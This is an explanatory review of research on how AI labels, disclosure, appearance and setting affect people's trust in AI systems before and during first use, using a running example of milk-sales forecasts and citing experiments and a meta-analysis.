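# How labels, appearance and setting shape human trust in AI systems before interaction

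## Trust formed before any interaction, and how it is measured

People form some trust or distrust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they see it do anything. They know its name and where it is used, and they may also know who made it or have seen a picture of it. Each of these is a surface identity cue, meaning information about what the system is that doesn't show how well it performs. Researchers have studied trust in machines since the 1980s, at first mostly in simulated industrial plants and later with automated cars, robots and chatbots.

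Most experiments on first impressions of AI randomly give people different descriptions of the same system and ask how far they trust it before they use it. Suppose a grocery chain gives 200 stock managers the same program for forecasting milk sales. A coin toss decides whether the supplier's note to each manager calls it "an algorithm" or "an AI agent", and the managers say how far they trust it before seeing a forecast. Their answers might well differ between the two groups, and if the difference is too large to be due to chance, it would have to come from the notes. With only two managers, it might come from the managers themselves.

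### Trust, reliance and calibration

AI researchers most often use a definition of trust from older work on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and vulnerability. An agent here is any person or machine that acts on somebody's behalf, so Ruth's algorithm and Owen's are both agents. The managers are vulnerable because the shelf stands empty if they order too little milk, and they have to pour milk away if they order too much. If the dairy took back unsold crates for free, the question of trust would hardly arise.

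Trust, on this definition, is a state of mind, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See place the two in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Owen believes that AI agents learn from past sales, so he feels confident in the program and intends to order whatever it forecasts. Then head office asks for a written justification of every automated order, and he types in his own figure because it is less work. He still trusts the program but does not rely on it. Ruth has no confidence in the program, but she relies on its forecast and presses "send" because the order form arrives with the figure already filled in and the lorry leaves in ten minutes.

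Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they complained that its answers were shallow, weak in mathematics and sometimes invented. They trusted their teaching assistants more but asked them for help less often, apparently because they found it socially harder to ask a person than a machine. Interviews cannot show how common this pattern is. In an experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision, talked to one of several versions of a chatbot, and then decided again. The versions differed in warmth and in how much they tailored their answers, but in every condition between 38 and 44 per cent of participants switched from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, and the link was modest.

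Some researchers nonetheless define trust as behavior. Scharowski's (2024) dissertation on measuring trust in AI, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2019 paper that defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction. By that definition, Ruth trusts the program. Two studies can then seem to contradict each other about trust when one measured what people felt and the other measured what they did.

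A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on. If the program's forecast falls within five crates of actual sales in eight weeks out of ten, that figure is the same for both managers. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's trustworthiness. If Ruth expects a good forecast in five weeks out of ten, she trusts the program too little, which Lee and See call distrust. If Owen expects one in all ten weeks, he trusts it too much, which they would call overtrust. Their review includes examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and may have lost the benefit of them.

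A cue that raises trust is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. If the words "AI agent" raised expectations a little, Ruth's would become more accurate and Owen's less accurate. As Scharowski points out, nobody can observe a system's trustworthiness directly. People judge from what they can perceive, which before first use may be a friend's recommendation or a certification label, and either can mislead.

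### Where initial trust comes from

The most widely used account of the sources of trust in machines is the three-layer model that Hoff and Bashir proposed in a 2015 review. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) summarises the layers as dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the task, its difficulty and risks, and the person's workload and mood. A driver may trust an automated car on a dry motorway but not when it overtakes in rain. Learned trust depends on what the person knows about the particular system.

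Learned trust has two parts. *Dynamic* learned trust grows or shrinks as a person uses the system and sees how reliable it is. *Initial* learned trust rests on knowledge from before first use, such as reputation or familiarity with a brand. A person can therefore have learned trust in a system they have never used, based on what they learned from other people, advertising, or a supplier's note. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust in fully automated driving system* makes the same distinction for cars, describing initial trust as that of a driver who has heard of the automation but has not yet used it.

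Initial trust, in the ordinary sense of the trust a person holds before seeing the system act, therefore draws on all three layers. Ruth brings her disposition, the situation adds something (milk is cheap, and she is in a hurry), and the note adds the initial learned part. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues report Hoff and Bashir's view that disposition matters most at this stage, when there is little else to go on. Trust propensity, the measurable form of that disposition, helps predict what people expect of a system. There are many experiments on labels, makers, faces and settings, partly because experimenters can change these easily but cannot quickly change a person's disposition.

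*More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) lists five categories of information people can learn from: a system's reputation, its purpose, how it works, its performance and its appearance. Before first use, people know about performance only from hearsay. Studies of trust between people suggest what they rely on instead. Robert, Dennis and Hung varied the characteristics and behaviour of members of virtual teams, who often start work together as strangers. They found that early trust came mainly from the category a member belonged to and the disposition of the person judging them. "Algorithm" and "AI agent" are also categories, but evidence from human teams cannot show whether people sort machines the way they sort colleagues.

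There is some direct evidence that reputation affects trust before interaction. *Examining initial trust development and trusting intentions toward humanoid social robots* (Hwang, Shim and Hwang, 2026) tested a model of trust before direct experience on 375 participants in the United States. Reputation was among the factors that mattered, along with the expected benefits of the service and "structural assurance", roughly the belief that rules and guarantees protect the user. The data supported only five of the model's nine hypotheses.

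### When researchers measure, and what they label

A study can measure trust before any output, at the first output, or after experience.

Before the program produces any output, Ruth has only the supplier's note. Researchers can ask her what she expects, or ask her to choose between the program and a colleague. Many use a vignette study, in which people judge a described situation and never use a system. Only measurements taken at this stage isolate initial trust, but the answers may have little to do with what people would do once they saw a real forecast.

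Ruth's first output from the program is a forecast of 160 crates. If she had expected to sell 100, she now has to decide whether the program is wrong or has accounted for something she missed, such as a school holiday. Her response mixes her initial trust with her opinion of this forecast. If an experimenter shows everyone the same forecast, any average difference between the responses of people who saw the label "algorithm" and those who saw "AI agent" still comes from the label. But the size of that difference may depend on the forecast, since a label could matter a great deal when the number is plausible and not at all when it is absurd.

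After experience, Ruth has compared forecasts with sales. Her trust now reflects the system's record, together with whatever remains of the first impression.

Authors use the word "initial" loosely, so trust measured after interaction can be mistaken for trust formed before it. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 21 people, most of them university students, inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory with the help of four automatic monitors that were right 100, 90, 80 or 70 per cent of the time. Participants inspected 30 glasses with each monitor. For each glass, they saw the monitor's recommendation, made their choice, learned the glass's true condition and then rated their trust. The paper reports that initial trust in the three imperfect monitors was about the same, around 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers smoothed the ratings over five trials, so even the earliest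 point on their curve averages several ratings, each given after a recommendation and its outcome. Participants had also just completed 30 trials with the perfect monitor. This doesn't undermine the study, which aimed to follow trust as it changes, but it means that the 0.6 measures trust after a little experience.

According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most earlier studies measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, after participants had used the system. Scharowski, citing two later reviews, writes that studies usually measure trust once, either before or after use, and that only a minority measure it repeatedly during use. When trust is measured only at the end, researchers cannot tell whether a label had no effect or had one that wore off.

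A label can apply to an AI system or to its output. The note to Owen labels the system, while a line under a news article that reads "written by AI" labels the output. Readers in the second case have the article in front of them, and the researcher usually asks them whether it is accurate and well written, and whether they would share it. Someone may rate the article lower because the publisher seems to have avoided some work, yet still be content to let the same system plan a journey. The effect of an output label thus combines opinions about the system, the publisher and the text. It may point in the same direction as initial trust in the system, but one cannot assume so. Many of the studies cited on first impressions of AI either label only the output or take their measurements at the first output or later. They are still evidence about labels, but only indirect evidence about what Owen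 thinks that morning.

### The measures

Rating scales are by far the most common instrument for measuring trust. Scharowski cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications use questionnaires. Yu and colleagues used a single item rated from 1 (distrust) to 7 (trust), with 4 as neutral. On longer scales, respondents rate their agreement with several statements, such as that the system is dependable. Questionnaires suit the definition of trust as an attitude, and people can answer them before the system produces any output. Their drawback is that respondents risk nothing by giving a high rating.

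Questionnaires can also introduce labels through their wording. By one estimate that Scharowski cites, more than half of the studies alter an established questionnaire, for example by changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence". Such terms affect how people judge a technology. If Owen's questionnaire asks about "the AI agent" and Ruth's asks about "the algorithm", each of them sees the label again while answering. Researchers who want to measure the effect of the note should keep the wording of the questions neutral.

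In the investment game, an investor decides how much money to hand to a partner, and the partner decides how much to return. The investor makes the first payment before the partner has returned anything, so it measures initial trust through behaviour rather than stated opinion. *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) reports a variant with 49 undergraduates, each of whom had $50 in a virtual account and could keep what was left at the end. In each of six rounds, the student lent a small, medium or large sum (from $1 up to $13) to a "runner", either a person or a humanoid robot, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and had promised to repay the loan with half the earnings. A first loan in such a game also reflects how much the student enjoys gambling. To make later cheating believable, the experimenters told students in the robot condition that the robot behaved in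 a self-preserving manner, so a difference in first loans between the two conditions could reflect this warning rather than the robot itself.

First-trial reliance is whether a person follows the system's first recommendation. In the cleanest design, participants answer alone, see the recommendation, and then answer again. The 75 participants in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* did this 40 times in a memory test. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether someone followed the system or already agreed with it. The design is now standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which used a sequence of this kind. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, and only two used people with expertise in the domain or in AI. In a study like the memory test, only the first of the 40 trials fully measures a first impression, at least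 if participants learn how they did. That leaves one observation per person, so a study needs a large number of people.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move. This is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Ruth first estimates 100 crates. The program advises 160, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 60 crates between her estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 30/60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the program, and 1 that she adopted its figure. The measure is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate. It goes above 1 if someone overshoots the advice and below 0 if they move away from it. Averages need care because a group mean of 0.5 can come from everyone going halfway, or from half the group ignoring the advice and half copying it.

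Both reliance measures record how much people followed the system, not whether they should have. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" only for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, which no one can demonstrate in a single trial. A study of first impressions can therefore find that a label raises or lowers reliance, but it can assess calibration only if it also establishes how good the system is.

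To compare results across such different scales, researchers often convert them to Cohen's d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other group) / pooled standard deviation

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within the groups. If one group rates its trust at 4.26 on average and another at 4.50, and the spread within each is 1.2, then d is −0.24/1.2, or −0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, a random person from the lower group will outscore a random person from the higher one about 44 per cent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent, and at d = −0.8 it would be about 29 per cent. A label with an effect of −0.2 can therefore shift the average of a large group quite reliably and still be of almost no use for predicting how much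 one person trusts an AI system.

### Five views

Researchers disagree about which cues shape initial trust most, and about whether the most common cue, the AI label, raises or lowers it. Some think the label lowers trust because people tend to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm's is as good or better (algorithm aversion). Others think it raises trust because people use a rule of thumb that machines are accurate, objective and unbiased (the machine heuristic). A third group thinks that knowing a system is a machine matters less than how it is described, including what it is called, who made it and what people claim it can do. A fourth group considers appearance most important, since a face, a voice or a humanlike body can lead people to attribute human qualities to the machine (anthropomorphism). Others think the task and setting matter most, so the same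 label might raise trust in a forecast but lower trust in marriage advice.

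## The view that an AI label causes distrust

On this view, people trust a judgement less once they learn that a machine made it, even if it is as good as a person's. Suppose Ruth estimates that she needs 100 crates of milk, and the grocery chain's regional buyer advises her to order 160. She might move most of the way to 160. If the program gave the same advice, she would move less, even though the advice is no worse. Researchers also use the term "algorithm aversion" for giving up on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but people can distrust the label without having seen any mistake.

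The view is most convincing where people rate the machine's work at least as highly as a person's until they learn where it came from. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found this with health information. They took answers that health professionals had written to questions such as what to do for burns. They then had GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from a huge body of text to write text of its own), answer the same questions at similar length. Each answer carried a label crediting it either to human professionals or to AI, and the label was false half the time. In an online survey, 142 people read six answers each and rated how far they trusted the information, on a scale from 1 to 5. These were the average ratings:

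| | Label: human professionals | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals wrote it | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Participants trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals' answers, but they trusted answers labelled as AI less than those labelled as human. They gave the lowest rating to professionals' answers labelled as AI. The AI label reduced trust by a similar amount whether the answer dealt with general health, symptoms or treatment, although a wrong answer about treatment could do more harm. A laboratory study with 40 people gave the same two results.

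Still, the drop is only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and nine in ten of the survey's participants were under 35. Participants rated the information in a text they were shown, so the survey measured trust in an output, not in a system they had yet to use. The design may also have increased the drop, because the human in the comparison was always a professional and each participant saw both labels.

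### How large the penalty is on average

A meta-analysis gives a better idea of how general the effect is because it pools the results of many studies. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 effects from experiments that appeared between 2002 and 2023 and had 76,142 participants in total. Nearly all of the effects compare people's responses to an AI with their responses to a human. The average is d = −0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14, so there is little doubt that people in these experiments responded less favourably to the AI on average. The responses include trust, but also feelings about the AI, choices between it and a person, and judgements of how well it performs.

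The average effect is small, and the effect varies a great deal between studies. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −1.20 (a strong preference for the human) to 0.78 (a strong preference for the AI). If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favor the AI. The average alone is therefore of very little use for predicting how, for example, stock managers would respond to a milk forecast.

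Zehnle and colleagues therefore looked for features of the studies that go with larger or smaller effects. These are the averages for the main groups, with the number of effects in brackets:

| Feature of the study | Average d |
|---|---|
| Type of AI | robots −0.83 (13); algorithms −0.24 (215); assistants −0.22 (98); systems −0.17 (102) |
| The AI's autonomy | extensive −0.28 (351); limited −0.05 (86) |
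| The AI's performance relative to the human's | worse −0.53 (28); equal −0.23 (102); better −0.11 (35) |
| The human in the comparison | expert −0.27 (355); non-expert 0.01 (83) |
| Who judges what | same people judge both −0.38 (47); different people judge each −0.19 (393) |
| Kind of response | feelings −0.31 (161); behaviour −0.22 (131); judgements of performance or competence −0.11 (121) |
| Year of publication | before 2010 −0.33 (14); 2010–14 −0.47 (29); 2015–19 −0.42 (97); from 2020 −0.12 (300) |
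| Field of use | transport −0.80 (7); law and public safety −0.45 (28); social welfare −0.40 (15); finance −0.26 (60); healthcare −0.19 (55); entertainment and lifestyle −0.18 (81); operations and management −0.12 (167) |

The best support for this view comes from the results on performance. Where the AI performed as well as the human, people responded to it less favourably, by 0.23. Where it performed better, people showed no clear preference for it, and the average effect was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. However, most of the 440 effects come from experiments that did not specify how the AI's performance compared with the human's, and people may have assumed that it was worse.

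In the figures for types of AI, robots lost four times as much goodwill as assistants, but this doesn't show that the word "robot" caused the difference. The robots and the assistants come from different experiments, and an experiment about a robot probably differs from one about a forecasting algorithm in the task and the risks as well as the name. No one in this comparison judged the same system under two names. The robot figure also rests on only 13 effects. The other three types lie within 0.07 of one another, which gives no reason to expect a large gap between Ruth, whose note uses the term "an algorithm", and Owen, whose note uses "an AI agent". Testing for a gap would require giving the same program both labels.

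The same caution applies to the averages for each field of use. Transport has the second most negative average in the table, but it is based on only seven effects. The difference between management and law could come from the stakes, from what people think AI can do, or from their wish to be treated as individuals. Comparing averages from separate studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

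The result depends on which human the AI is compared with. The AI does worse than experts by 0.27 but no differently from non-experts. About four in five effects come from comparisons with an expert, so the overall average mostly reflects how people weigh a machine against a doctor, a financial adviser or another expert. People who prefer a doctor's opinion to a program's would presumably prefer it to a neighbour's as well. This is a problem for the strong form of the view, because preferring experts is often sensible and is not the same as distrusting machines. It also means that Ruth's response to the program could depend on whether she would otherwise ask the regional buyer or the new trainee.

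The effect also doubles when the same people judge both the AI and the human, perhaps because the contrast draws attention to the label. Participants who see the label change from one item to the next may also guess what the researchers are looking for. In ordinary life, people often see one label at a time, as Ruth does with the supplier's note, and −0.19 is the more relevant figure for those cases.

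The effect varies more with the date of the study than with almost any other factor. The average was −0.42 in the five years before 2020 and has been −0.12 since. For judgements of performance or competence, it went from −0.31 to roughly zero (0.02), while the effects on feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) remained somewhat negative. Trust as Lee and See define it is closer to a judgement of competence than to liking. By their definition, recent studies show hardly any distrust on average, though people still like the AI less and choose it less often. The decline may partly reflect a change in the tasks researchers study. The newest experiments date from 2023, so participants had known chatbots such as ChatGPT for at most about a year.

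Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that the effects shrink as studies come closer to real life, and that resistance to AI is often a product of how researchers study it. The individual comparisons support this only weakly. The average effect is −0.14 where researchers measured actual behaviour and −0.23 where they did not, and −0.16 where participants had a real incentive to answer well and −0.22 where they had none. Both differences fit the conclusion, but neither is statistically significant. Field studies, which take place outside a laboratory or survey, do not fit it. Their average is more negative than that of other studies (−0.25 against −0.21), though there are only 21 field effects. A combined test could still show that several small differences add up to a real trend.

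### What readers think the label means

Autonomy is one of the few features that sharply separate the effects. The average effect is −0.28 when the AI acts largely by itself and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, when its role is limited. People might therefore object more to the absence of a person than to a machine's involvement. The meta-analysis is not enough to establish this because it compares different studies, but an experiment can test it by keeping the text the same and changing what readers believe about how it was produced.

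In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on news headlines. In their first study, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half of the stories were true and half were false, and each headline was either the original or a version ChatGPT had written from the article. One group saw no labels. Other groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all of ChatGPT's headlines, on half of them, or on half of ChatGPT's and half of the originals. Another group saw a "false" label on the false stories. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, using a six-point scale.

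Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The AI label lowered the combined ratings of accuracy and sharing by 0.17 points. Original headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated lost about as much, between 0.12 and 0.20 points depending on the comparison. Like the health labels, the AI label therefore had a similar effect whether or not AI had written the text. It also lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, so it did not help people tell them apart. But readers did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false", since the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and the "false" label lowered them by 9.33.

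The second study, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, examined why. Some participants saw AI labels with no explanation, while others first read one of three definitions of the label. Under the weakest definition, a journalist had chosen the topic and written the article, and AI had only improved its clarity and style. Under the middle one, the journalist had chosen the topic and supplied sources, and AI had used them to write a first draft. Under the strongest, AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

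The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points compared with unlabelled headlines when it had no explanation, and by a similar 0.08 points when it came with the strongest definition. It had no detectable effect with the other two definitions. Altay and Gilardi infer that readers who get no explanation assume full automation, and that this assumption makes them sceptical.

The participants' own answers support a slightly narrower reading. When asked what "AI-generated" means, they agreed most that AI wrote the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral) and tended to disagree that it selected the topic (3.29). They seem to have pictured AI writing the text, possibly on a topic that a person had given it. Because the effects are so small, a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a weak effect. Even so, readers given the middle definition rated the labelled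 headlines significantly higher than readers given no definition, so the explanation itself made a difference. Among the American participants alone, only the weakest definition made such a difference.

The word "AI" doesn't specify how much of the text came from a person, and readers seem to have marked headlines down because of what they assumed about this. If they had objected to any use of AI, they should also have marked down headlines for which AI had written only the first draft. A publisher could correct the assumption by saying what the AI did. The assumption may be fair in some cases, because an article that nobody has checked is more likely to contain an error.

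Other news experiments, which Altay and Gilardi review, fit this explanation fairly well. Toff and Simon found that readers considered articles with an AI label less trustworthy, though not less accurate, and that the difference was much smaller when the article listed the AI's sources, which gave readers something to check. An older Dutch experiment by van der Kaa and Krahmer fits the idea of general distrust less well. Journalists preferred articles with a human label, but other participants tended to prefer those with a computer label.

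Longoni and colleagues found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when they saw both AI and human labels. This increase is close to the doubling that Zehnle and colleagues found across separate studies in their meta-analysis, but it comes from a single line of research on the same sort of material.

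None of this shows that readers came to distrust an AI system. Altay and Gilardi found that exposure to the labels did not change participants' trust in news or journalists or, in the first study, their attitudes towards AI. Readers can apparently rate a labelled headline lower without thinking worse of AI.

### When the label is relevant information

Labels on images raise a further difficulty, because viewers often should be less inclined to believe what an AI-generated image shows. Unlike a photograph, it isn't evidence that something happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. After some unrelated tasks, participants said whether they believed the post's claim, for instance that Donald Trump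 had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York.

Across all the labels the researchers tested, belief fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, but these figures include labels such as "false" and "manipulated". The "AI-generated" label alone lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, about half as much as "manipulated" (0.27). In the second, where the researchers combined different phrases in the same label, saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 on average.

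All the claims were misleading, so participants' lower belief in them could reflect either distrust of AI or a correct inference about the picture. An experiment with accurate claims illustrated by AI would be a better test, as the headline experiment was for text. The "AI-generated" label also had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. Some people share a picture because it is funny, and the label doesn't change that. The label may also have been too small to matter much, since some participants said they had missed it at first.

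In a more recent experiment, reported in *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, Liu and Lu (2026) showed 617 people an AI-generated video of high or low quality, with or without an AI label. The label made the video seem less authentic, but it had no direct effect on trust or on people's intention to adopt such content. People who found the video more authentic tended to process it more carefully, and those who processed it more carefully tended to trust it more, so the label may have slightly reduced trust indirectly.

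### Sales calls

The experiments described so far asked people for ratings, but the largest effect of disclosure comes from a study that measured purchases. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

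This study is closer to Ruth and Owen's situation than any study of headline ratings. Some customers learned that they were dealing with a machine before it made its pitch, and the bot made the same highly structured call whether or not it disclosed its identity. Customers who knew were curt and their calls were shorter. The analysis suggests that they thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its sales when undisclosed show that it was competent enough for the job. Disclosing later in the call reduced the negative effect, and customers who had experience with AI reacted less strongly to disclosure.

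A purchase depends on more than trust, though. Most people find it much more awkward to cut off a polite salesperson than a machine. Some customers who bought from an undisclosed bot may have done so partly because they thought a person was waiting for an answer. Disclosure would then have removed that social pressure, perhaps without much changing their confidence in the offer. Customers also considered the disclosed bot less knowledgeable, which suggests that social pressure isn't the whole explanation, but this finding doesn't show how much of the drop in purchases was due to trust.

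A later experiment with phone calls found a far smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2025) reports on a Chinese truck-sharing platform where a voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers at random with different versions of its script. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot reduced the probability that a driver responded by about 11 per cent. The earlier study measured purchases rather than responses, so the percentages are only loosely comparable. The difference in setting may also matter. The sales bot was trying to sell something to customers, while the drivers got a call from a dispatcher on a platform they used for work, and people with a reason to stay on the line may care less about who or what is calling.

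Researchers also disagree about the cause. Assumptions about automation explained the headline results, but De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues point to a different cause. They ran three experiments with working sales chatbots, and their policy brief, *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), attributes the negative effect of disclosure to what they call speciesism, a bias in favour of humans and against non-human entities. If they are right, explaining what the bot does would not remove the penalty, because people would object to the machine as such. The brief also recommends disclosure before the conversation starts, combined with a sociable style, whereas the 2019 experiment found that late disclosure did less harm.

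### Cooperation with a bot

Games make it easier to study trust in a partner, as opposed to a product or a text. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but in any single round a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation therefore makes sense mainly for players who expect the other to reciprocate in later rounds.

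The experiment had 698 participants, who each played at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot. The researchers told about half of them truthfully which it was and told the others the opposite. Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with real bots and 41 per cent of rounds with real people. The bot drew more cooperation because it rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. But participants who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage.

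Surprisingly, the label made no significant difference in the first round, the only one that measures initial trust. It did in the second and third rounds, even after Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accounted for how the partner had played so far. The label seems to have affected how people treated a partner they had already seen play more than whether they cooperated at first. This interpretation is tentative, because the first-round estimate also points towards less cooperation with bots and is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

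The gap between the labels lasted through all 50 rounds, but in later rounds people may have been reacting partly to the bot's behavior and not only to its label. The bot adjusted its strategy to the payoffs it received. When people defected against it, its expected payoff fell and it became less likely to try for mutual cooperation again. People who knew they were playing a bot defected more, so the label indirectly made the bot less cooperative. A human partner who met with more defection would probably have become less cooperative as well.

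People may defect against a bot because they distrust it and expect it to cheat them, or because they feel no guilt about cheating it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people break promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person, which fits the second explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask participants to predict their partner's next move before making their own. If those who believed they faced a bot predicted as much cooperation as the others but still defected more, a lack of consideration for machines would explain the difference better than distrust.

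The researchers also tried to remove the penalty. Before the game, they told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. Players who cooperated more did tend to earn more, with both bots and people, but the message made almost no difference to how participants played. Even a selfish player who believed it should have cooperated more, so the participants either did not believe it or did not act on it.

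## The view that an AI label causes trust

People who take advantage of a bot in a game may still trust it to forecast milk sales. Some researchers think that people generally trust advice more once they learn that a machine produced it. If the regional buyer tells Ruth to order 160 crates, she may suspect that he is guessing or trying to please the dairy. A program has no motive to please the dairy, and it doesn't get tired or lose count. If people expect machines to be accurate and impartial, the word "algorithm" in the supplier's note could be enough for Ruth to defer to the forecast before she knows anything about its quality. People already defer to some machines, such as pocket calculators, whose results hardly anyone checks by hand.

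### The machine heuristic

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) calls this expectation the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that if a machine chose something, the choice must be objective and free from ideological bias. Sundar argued that people rely on such rules because they meet far more information online than they can weigh. His evidence was an experiment he had run with Nass, in which people read identical online news stories but were told that different sources had selected them. They rated the stories as higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. But their favourite source was "other users", who are neither machines nor especially objective, so the result could reflect either a belief in impartial machines or a dislike of editors.

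In Ruth's case, the heuristic would work in three steps, any of which can fail. She notices the word "algorithm" in the note. The word brings to mind a stereotype of machines as accurate and impartial. She then accepts the figure of 160 because of that stereotype, before asking whether anyone could sell that much milk in a wet week in February.

Ruth may miss the label, as some participants in the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues did at first, or she may notice something that competes with it. Sundar expected a humanlike interface to weaken the heuristic because people would respond to the program more as a social partner. If the supplier had called the program Molly and given it a face, Ruth might think less about its objectivity.

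The stereotype of machines may also be less favorable than the heuristic assumes. *Machine heuristic* (2024) uses three surveys, with 1,129 participants in total, to develop a scale of how strongly a person holds the rule. The words people associated with machines fell into six groups: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. A manager who thinks machines are rigid has a reason to ignore the forecast in the week of the village fair. People also don't always consider machines impartial. In a health-advice experiment described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, the data did not support the researchers' idea that participants might see AI sources as less biased than a human nurse.

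The more strongly people hold the stereotype, known as the positive machine heuristic, the more they seem to trust machines. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed 291 American adults the verdicts of human or AI fact-checkers. Participants' trust depended on how far the interface triggered the heuristic. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) showed 233 people a short factual tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Those who believed more strongly in the heuristic rated the source as more credible and objective. Whether the source was human or AI made no significant difference overall, and an unplanned analysis found a difference only among the strongest believers. The paper concludes that the heuristic increasingly operates whether the source is human or AI. If so, the scale used to measure belief in the heuristic may partly measure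 a willingness to believe sources in general.

Research on automated news is also inconclusive. According to *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025), some studies have found that readers prefer machine authors, others that they prefer human authors, and others no difference.

The claim that people accept a machine's output before examining it is the hardest to test. Ratings do not show which came first, but response times provide some evidence. In an experiment reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants agreed with algorithmic and human advice equally often but took longer to accept the algorithmic advice. A statistical model of their choices and response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before either accepting or rejecting the algorithm's advice. People who simply applied a favourable stereotype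 should have been faster. Sundar allows that a heuristic can guide careful thought as well as replace it, so the result counts mainly against automatic deference.

### The same number from an algorithm or from people

The strongest evidence that the label itself can raise trust comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their main experiments, participants made numerical estimates before and after receiving advice. Everyone working on a given question received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. (The number was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so both descriptions were more or less true.) These were the average weights of advice:

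| Task | Participants | Label: algorithm | Label: people | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Participants in an earlier experiment |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 275 other participants |
| How much one person would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 48 participants in another study |
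| The photograph again, with a student sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 | One other participant |

With the weights in the first row, Ruth would raise her estimate from 100 crates to 127 if she thought the advice of 160 came from an algorithm, and to 118 if she thought it came from other people. Where Logg and colleagues report an effect size for these experiments, it is between 0.42 and 0.44, about twice the average penalty in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues and in the opposite direction. The greater weight on algorithms' advice also surprised other researchers. The 119 who tried to predict the results of the dating experiment expected participants to give people's advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, on average.

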